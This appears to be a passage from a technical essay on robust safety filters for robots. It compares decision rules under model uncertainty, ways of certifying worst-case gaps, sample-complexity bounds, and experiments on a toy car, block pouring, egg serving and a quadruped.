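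Policies can also be compared by CVaR, their average score over the worst fraction α of the models, weighted by probability. Suppose the adverse model has a 20% probability. At α = 1, D has the highest score, 0.66. At α = 0.25, the adverse model makes up four fifths of the worst quarter, and B overtakes D by 0.26 to 0.24. At α = 0.2, only the adverse model counts. Rigter applies CVaR to a robot that updates its beliefs about the model as it acts, which guards against both an unfavorable model and bad luck within it.

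CVaR's main drawback is that it needs a distribution, and the tail is the hardest part to estimate. If the designer believes that a fast tilt flips 1% of eggs, they will calculate that the worst 5% of outcomes average 0.6. If it actually flips 10%, the true average is −1. The designer can protect against this error by taking the lowest CVaR over a set of models, but must then again decide which models to include.

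### What each rule gives up

Decision theorists have compared such rules since the mid-twentieth century. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) attribute maximin, the pessimist's rule of maximizing the worst outcome, to Abraham Wald, and the rule of least regret to Leonard Savage. They suggest Savage's rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in 1954) compares decision rules using axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. Each decision is represented by a table whose rows are the options and whose columns are the possible states of the world, here the models. The paper covers the rules of Wald, Savage, Laplace and Hurwicz. Laplace's rule gives every column equal weight. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. According to *Hurwicz's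 Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had characterized his rule before Milnor's paper, using axioms that he credited to Chernoff.

Each rule breaks at least one attractive axiom.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | What the axiom requires |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (Wald) | Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option in one column leaves the order unchanged |
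| Least regret (Savage) | Row adjunction | Adding a new option leaves the order of the old ones unchanged |
| Equal weights (Laplace) | Column duplication | Listing a column twice leaves the order unchanged |
| Best and worst (Hurwicz) | Column linearity and convexity | Convexity: a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either |

The four policies illustrate the first three. If every policy's nominal value drops by 0.5, the differences between policies under each model stay the same, but D now has the best worst-case value, 0.1, compared with 0 for B. If a designer weights all models equally and splits the adverse model into four identical copies, its total weight rises from one half to four fifths, and B's average overtakes D's.

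Regret depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a fifth policy, X, with a value of −1 under the nominal model and 0.7 under the adverse one. X has the highest regret, 1.9, so nobody who minimizes regret would choose it. But adding X raises the best value under the adverse model to 0.7, which increases D's regret to 0.6 and B's to 0.5, reversing their order. The gaps of the original four policies don't change, because X's worst case of −1 is lower than B's. A new policy with a better worst case than B's would raise all four gaps by the same amount, which would also preserve their order.

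For a safety policy, column linearity seems the easier axiom to give up. It gives a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 the same weight as a drop from 0.05 to −0.05, although only the second is a failure under deterministic dynamics. Letting the choice between B and D depend on X is harder to justify.

The worst-case safety value averages over chance within each model before taking the minimum, so it is closer to a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989 than to Wald's rule. In their rule, the decision maker has a set of probability distributions and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires the order of two options to stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. They require this only when the third option has the same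 payoff in every state.

An example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why one might accept the weaker axiom. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* reports that most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The second pair of bets just adds yellow to each bet in the first, so under Savage's "sure-thing principle" the preference should not switch.

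Comparing the bets by their lowest expected payoff explains both choices. A bet on red is worth $33 whatever the proportion, while a bet on black may be worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is always worth $67, while one on red or yellow may be worth only $33. Worst-case regret explains neither choice, because either bet in each pair can turn out to be worth up to $33 less than the other, so the two tie. Ellsberg also concludes that the ordinary minimax rule does not fit the pattern. The rule ranks all four bets equally when it is applied to the color of the ball instead of the contents of the urn, because each bet can pay nothing.

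### Does maximin ignore likelihood?

The best-known objection to maximin is that it treats unlikely possibilities the same as likely ones. It selects B over D whether the adverse model has a probability of one half or one in a million. Rigter considers this a shortcoming of robust planning in general, because it may worsen performance in the vast majority of cases to improve performance in a highly unlikely one.

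Defenders reply that usable probabilities may not exist. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg recalls Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Knight held that such probabilities do not apply when the decision maker doesn't know how often the relevant events occur. An average over models would then rest on invented weights, and the ranking of A, B and D depends on those weights.

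Likelihood also affects the worst-case value in two ways. Each model assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the designer leaves out models that seem too implausible. This only partly answers the objection, because the cutoff is abrupt. The oily spatula can determine the choice of policy by itself at a KL radius of 0.16 but has no influence at 0.15.

The strength of the reply depends on what the designer knows. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot has no record of how often spatulas are oily, so a guarantee that holds for all plausible friction values is worth some loss in average performance. A restaurant that has logged ten thousand servings has a good estimate of that frequency. Planning for the worst friction in the set would ignore the estimate, whereas optimizing CVaR would use it and still give extra weight to broken eggs.

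## Measuring the gap, and what experiments have found

To compare policies by their worst cases, a designer has to find those cases, whichever rule they prefer. A short formula gives them for the fast and slow tilts. For a trained network that takes a thousand numbers as input, designers usually search for the worst case, for example by training an adversary against the policy and recording how badly the policy does.

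A search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, because J(π, z) is at most V_f(π, z) for any model f that the search finds. Subtracting the search results for two policies therefore gives a difference between two upper bounds, which can be too large or too small. At a KL radius of 0.154, the fast tilt guarantees 0.4 and the slow tilt 0.5. If the search against the fast tilt stops at a 20% chance of a flip, the fast tilt appears to guarantee 0.6, and its gap of 0.1 disappears. At a radius of 0.092, where both tilts guarantee 0.5, the same incomplete search would give the slow tilt a gap of 0.1 that it doesn't have.

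### Certifying a small gap

To prove that a gap is small, one needs a lower bound L on the policy's worst-case value and an upper bound U on the best worst-case value of any policy. The gap is then at most U − L.

As with coupled sets, the upper bound U can be the highest value that any policy reaches under a single fixed model g from the uncertainty set. The lower bound has to come from a method that never overestimates the true minimum. The KL formula is one such method, because every choice of λ gives a number at or below that minimum. For the fast tilt at a radius of 0.154, λ = 1 gives 0.352, while the true minimum is 0.4. If g is the model with a 30% chance of a flip, the best policy under g is the slow tilt, with a value of 0.5. The fast tilt's gap is therefore at most 0.5 − 0.352 = 0.148. The actual gap is 0.1.

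A poor choice of g makes the bound looser, but it still holds. The nominal model gives U = 0.8 and a bound of 0.448. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the pessimistic model from the saddle point gives the best possible U, because the best value under that model equals the best worst-case value.

A search can still prove that a gap exists. If the slow tilt is sure to get 0.5 and a search finds a plausible model under which the fast tilt gets 0.45, the fast tilt has a gap of at least 0.05.

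In problems with many steps, one can obtain L from a guess W at the policy's worst-case value in every state. If applying the robust update for that policy doesn't lower W in any state, then W is a lower bound, because the update preserves order and repeating it converges to the true worst-case value. If the update lowers W by up to η in some states, subtracting η/(1 − γ) from W in every state gives a lower bound. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, that means subtracting 0.1.

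The condition has to hold in every state, and when a state consists of a thousand numbers, there are too many states to check. Checking a random sample shows only that violations are rare among states like those in the sample. The upper bound is also hard to establish. The value of a policy trained for the model g can't serve as the bound, because the best policy under g might do better. The present margin ℓ(z) is always a valid U, though usually a loose one. For systems with few state variables, a numerical solution on a grid can supply both bounds, up to the error of the grid.

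### How much data a small gap requires

Another kind of guarantee specifies how many samples a learning algorithm needs before its policy has, with high probability, a gap of at most ε in every state. The results below are for cumulative reward, with S states, A actions and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The radius of the uncertainty set is r, and p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

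| Setting | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, one model | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation, 2022 | S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Total variation, best bound since | SA · min{1/r, 1/(1 − γ)} / ((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| KL, 2022 | S²A · exp(1/(1 − γ)) / (r²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL, 2026, r at most 1 | SA · (min{exp(2r/p), 1 + 2√r/p, 2/p} + √r/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| KL, 2026, r at least log(1/p) | SA / p |

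The 2022 bounds are from Panaganti and Kalathil. Their algorithm estimates the nominal model by counting transitions, builds an uncertainty set around that estimate, and solves the robust Bellman equation. The bound for KL sets has an exponential factor of about 3 × 10⁴³ when γ = 0.99, which makes it useless in practice.

Later analyses avoided that factor, and Wang and colleagues tighten the best of those bounds for essentially the same algorithm. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a radius of 0.154, their bound is about 119 times the number of samples required for ordinary learning. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about 18 times as many samples as ordinary learning, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so KL robustness does require extra data. This extra requirement disappears below a radius of about 0.0001.

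With total variation sets, robustness can reduce the amount of data needed. At a radius of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the best bound is one twentieth of the bound for ordinary learning. The adversary can always move a fifth of the probability to the worst state, which brings the values of all states closer together. For rewards between 0 and 1, these values differ by at most about 4.8, whereas ordinary returns can differ by 100. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that matching upper and lower bounds settle how much data total variation sets need, while other sets can need more data than ordinary learning. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* obtains matching bounds for long-run average reward with total variation sets, but leaves open other distances and more coupled sets, such as those with a shared friction.

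Panaganti and Kalathil's proof for total variation also works for safety values, with a weaker dependence on the discount factor γ. Their error bound has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the range of returns and another from errors that accumulate over time. Safety values have a range of only 2, which removes the first factor, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) instead of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

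A robot in a kitchen can't draw samples from any state it likes. *ORVIT* (2025) studies learners that, like this robot, gather data only by acting. For uncertainty sets based on the chi-square divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, the number of samples needed grows linearly with the set's radius, as in earlier results that assume a simulator. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that the transitions that matter most in the worst case may occur rarely or never in ordinary operation. These bounds also assume a finite number of states, so none covers the egg robot, whose state is continuous.

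### The simulated car

Seo and Bajcsy therefore judge their trained policies by how often the robot fails. Their first test uses the toy car, with either flipped steering or the velocity disturbances described earlier, which they call position disturbances. They trained the world model on 4,000 recorded runs with random actions and disturbances, then trained several safety filters on that same model.

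The nominal filter averages over the model's predictions. The worst-of-ten filter draws ten possible next states and uses the least safe one. The CVaR filters average over the worst 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of sampled outcomes. The robust filter trains an adversary inside the calibrated uncertainty set. Each filter supervised 1,000 random action sequences, overriding an action when its safety value was zero or less. Half of the sequences were safe, and half would have led to a crash under the worst-case disturbance without a filter.

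| Filter | Accuracy, flips | Failures, flips | Accuracy, position | Failures, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.932 | 0.114 | 0.831 | 0.218 |
| Worst of ten | 0.959 | 0.061 | 0.911 | 0.034 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.944 | 0.062 | 0.943 | 0.084 |
| Robust | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.956 | 0.021 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly. The robust filter cut failures by two thirds with flipped steering and by nine tenths with position disturbances.

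Seo and Bajcsy used the worst-case disturbance to select the action sequences, but they don't specify which disturbances acted on the car once a filter was supervising it. If the disturbances were random, the failure rates are averages over random disturbances. If they were the worst ones from the grid solution, they were the worst for an ideal controller, and a different disturbance might make a particular filter fail more often. In either case, a filter's worst-case failure rate could be higher than the table shows.

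Worst-of-ten sampling matches the robust filter's accuracy with flipped steering. This is unsurprising if each sign is about equally likely, since ten samples then miss the harmful one only about once in a thousand times. Sampling works less well when the harmful outcome is rare or there are many possibilities. If an egg has a 10% chance of being flipped, ten samples miss the flip about 35% of the time. When at least one sample includes the flip, the filter treats it as certain, although it isn't certain under any model within a radius below log 10 (about 2.3). *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* makes this second objection in general form. Worst-of-ten sampling would give the fast tilt an average value of about −0.3, although the tilt's worst-case value at a radius of 0.154 is 0.4.

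The worst-of-ten filter also missed fewer unsafe states than the robust filter with flipped steering, 2.6% compared with 4.6%, yet it let the car crash more often. Its fallback policy may have been worse, or it may have made its mistakes in states that the car often visited. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right because they weight every state on the grid equally.

Seo and Bajcsy show that driving straight is an optimal robust action when an adversary can flip the steering. Because the adversary sees the steering command, it can make any helpful turn harmful, so the car loses nothing by not turning. One could therefore check the learned fallback by comparing its value with that of a fallback that always drives straight, starting both from the same states and running them against the same adversary. The paper's experiments don't include that comparison.

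### Pouring blocks

The next test used a simulated robot arm that tilts an orange block so that a green block slides off it onto a blue one. The robot receives only camera images and the position of its arm. At the start of each run, the simulator draws the green block's mass, friction and bounciness at random from fixed ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for static friction, and keeps them constant throughout the run.

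Two ordinary policies each attempted the task 2,000 times: DreamerV3, trained by reinforcement learning, and a diffusion policy, trained to imitate 500 successful demonstrations. Runs could also time out, so the success and failure rates need not add up to 1. In the table, "no familiarity limit" means a robust filter whose adversary may steer the world model into states unlike its training data.

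| Filter | DreamerV3, success | DreamerV3, failure | Diffusion, success | Diffusion, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Nominal | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Worst of ten | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| No familiarity limit | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Robust | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The nominal filter hardly helped, while the robust filter reduced failures by about two thirds with DreamerV3 and by two fifths with the diffusion policy. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance with 2,000 runs. Two other filters failed less often than the robust one with the diffusion policy, but a robot can easily have a low failure rate if it seldom pours. The CVaR filter failed in 19% of runs and finished the task in only 13%, and the filter without the familiarity limit failed in 11% and never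 finished.

These runs measure average performance over random physical parameters. A rare combination of low friction and high mass could make the robust filter fail every time it occurred, yet barely change the filter's average failure rate.

A second experiment comes closer to a worst-case test. Seo and Bajcsy took 100 successful runs by a human operator and replayed the same actions under 20 physics settings, with each filter active in turn. For each filter, they counted how many of the 100 runs avoided failure under all 20 settings.

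| Filter | Success | Failure | No failure in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Nominal | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Worst of ten | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| No familiarity limit | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Robust | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The difference between 0.11 and 0.77 is the strongest evidence in the simulations that the robust filter handles varied dynamics. Compared with the unfiltered replays, it cut failures from 47% to 11%, but the success rate stayed at about a third, so most of the prevented failures became timeouts. This may be partly because recorded actions no longer suit the situation once a filter has intervened.

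One can estimate the gap roughly from these numbers by treating the 20 settings as the entire uncertainty set. Suppose the margin is 1 until a failure and −1 afterwards, there is no discount, and the physics alone determines how a replay ends. A replay's worst-case value is then 1 if it survives all 20 settings and −1 otherwise. The average is 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54 with the robust filter, −0.78 with the nominal filter and 0.80 without the familiarity limit. The best policy from each starting state does at least as well as the policy without that limit, so the average gap is at least 0.80 − 0.54 = 0.26 with the robust filter and at least 1.58 with the nominal filter.

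This calculation favors the filter that almost never lets the robot finish its task, because the gap measures only safety. Applying the criterion to the robot and its filter together rewards doing nothing. It makes more sense to apply it to the fallback policy alone, whose only job is to avoid failure.

### With the physics held fixed

Seo and Bajcsy then repeated the pouring task with the same physics in every run. The remaining uncertainty came from details the cameras couldn't resolve, such as a small difference in the block's angle, and from errors in the world model. With DreamerV3, the failure rate fell from 56% without a filter to 39% with the nominal filter and 18% with the robust one. With the diffusion policy, it fell from 51% to 35% and 25%, respectively. As expected, the nominal filter did much better than it had under varied physics, but the robust filter still outperformed it.

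For the diffusion policy, Seo and Bajcsy also list the failure rate among runs in which the filter intervened, which was 0.25 for the nominal filter and 0.27 for the robust one. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the robust filter gained nothing from better manoeuvres. The nominal filter's failure rate over all runs was 0.35, so the rate must have been above 0.35 in the runs where it never intervened. Its main weakness would then have been failing to intervene when it needed to.

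However, the 0.25 may be a misprint. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.43, but the listed standard deviation is 0.48, which fits a rate of 0.35. If the rate was 0.35, the robust filter would also have done better after intervening.

The failure rate after intervention is a weak measure of the fallback because different filters intervene in different runs. A filter that intervenes only when failure is nearly certain will have a high rate even with an excellent fallback, while one that intervenes at the slightest risk will include many runs that would have gone well anyway. In the main pouring test with DreamerV3, the rates were 0.82 for the nominal filter and 0.20 for the robust one, and Seo and Bajcsy note that the robust filter intervened more often.

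The experiments also measured how much the safety value changes after each intervention. Under varied physics with DreamerV3, it rose by 0.22 on average with the robust filter and fell by 0.12 with the nominal one. But each filter's change is measured with its own learned value, so the two numbers have no common scale.

### Serving eggs

For the egg task, Seo and Bajcsy recorded 900 runs by a human operator and labelled failures frame by frame. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They then replayed 20 successful and 30 failed runs on all three surfaces, for 150 trials per filter. The robust filter had fewer failures than the nominal one on every surface, and it kept more of the runs safe on all three. Seo and Bajcsy report that failures in safety filtering on the real robot fell overall from 44% to 13%.

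The researchers used only three surfaces and chose them by hand, so staying safe on all three is limited evidence of safety in the worst case. The replays also began with a higher share of failing runs than a competent policy would produce.

The tests with autonomous policies were smaller. Seo and Bajcsy fine-tuned π₀.₅, a general-purpose robot model, on the egg task. This model and the diffusion policy each attempted the task 20 times with each filter, on one kind of tape. The robust filter raised their success rates more than the nominal filter did.

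In another test, π₀.₅ proposed eight short action sequences at a time, and the world model predicted the outcome of each. Choosing the sequence with the best pessimistic prediction raised success from 7 of 20 trials to 14 of 20. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Choosing by the nominal prediction brought no improvement over the policy on its own. The test didn't involve a fallback policy, so it supports pessimistic prediction in general but isn't direct evidence about the gap of a safety policy.

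### The fallback policy's share

None of these failure rates measures the gap or isolates the effect of the fallback policy. The nominal and robust filters differ in both the value that triggers an intervention and the policy that then takes over, and either difference could account for most of the improvement.

A researcher could separate the effects of the trigger and the fallback by combining each filter's trigger with each filter's fallback and testing all four combinations under the same disturbances. If the robust trigger with the nominal fallback prevented nearly as many failures as the full robust filter, earlier warning would explain the result. Starting both fallbacks from identical states would be better still, because a fallback that is triggered earlier also starts from an easier situation.

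One could compute the gap directly for the toy car. Seo and Bajcsy have already solved for the best worst-case value at each of the grid's 125,000 points. Solving again with the learned fallback fixed, so that only the adversary makes choices, would give the fallback's worst-case value. The gap at each point is the difference between these two values, provided that both calculations use the same margins and discount. The fallback acts on the world model's state, so the researcher would also have to render an image for each grid point and decide what recent history to give the encoder.

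### Other adversarially trained safety policies

Seo and Bajcsy's training method builds on *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023), which trains a controller and a disturbance against each other in simulated games while a third network learns the safety value. *ISAACS* also ranks past versions by how often each wins against all its opponents. Playing against the best of them prevents the controller from adapting to a single adversary. In *ISAACS*, unlike in Seo and Bajcsy's method, the disturbance has a physical meaning and the designer chooses its bound.

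Hsu and colleagues tested their method on a car with five state variables, close to the most that numerical methods can handle, and used the numerical solution as the reference. Before allowing an action, their strictest filter simulates the fallback from the state the action would lead to, then computes every state the car could reach under any allowed disturbance while tracking that path. It allows the action if none of those states is a failure. This filter had no violations in their tests, and simpler filters that relied on the learned value or a single simulated game rarely failed.

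The check provides the kind of lower bound a certificate needs because it covers all disturbances within the disturbance limit, not just those a search found. It requires explicit dynamics and a bounded disturbance, and the egg robot has neither.

A successor, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), applies adversarial training to a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary can push the robot's body at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons. A trial counts as a failure if a corner of the body comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment, like Seo and Bajcsy's, raised this to 38%, and a filter that makes gradual corrections raised it to 100%.

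The gradual filter looks for the action closest to the ordinary policy's action, among those that preserve a set share of the current safety value even under the predicted worst disturbance. It therefore starts correcting the robot well before the value reaches zero, which leaves room for errors in the learned networks. The switching filter leaves no such room, and it also made the robot jerk back and forth between the two policies. Both filters came from the same adversarial training, so much of the difference between 38% and 100% probably comes from how the filter intervenes, and a filter can still fail often even if its safety policy has a small gap.

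If all 50 of 50 trials are safe, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Oh and colleagues trained the disturbance against many versions of the controller to make it harder to exploit, but they claim only that it is locally the worst, so a very different pattern of pushes might do more harm.

They came closer to measuring a gap on a pendulum with two state variables. For each of three filters, they fixed the filter's action in every state of a grid and computed the most harmful disturbance against it, which is the calculation that gives a policy's worst-case value. They also solved for the largest set of states from which any controller can stay safe. The learned filter's safe set nearly filled this largest set, while the sets of two filters based on hand-designed formulas were much smaller.

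All three filters avoided failure in all 20 runs, which started near the edge of each filter's own safe set, even though one of the hand-designed formulas isn't valid when the motor's limited strength is considered. The failure rates were therefore identical for filters that protect very different ranges of states. The difference between each controller's worst-case value and the best controller's, calculated at each state, would have shown where each one falls short.
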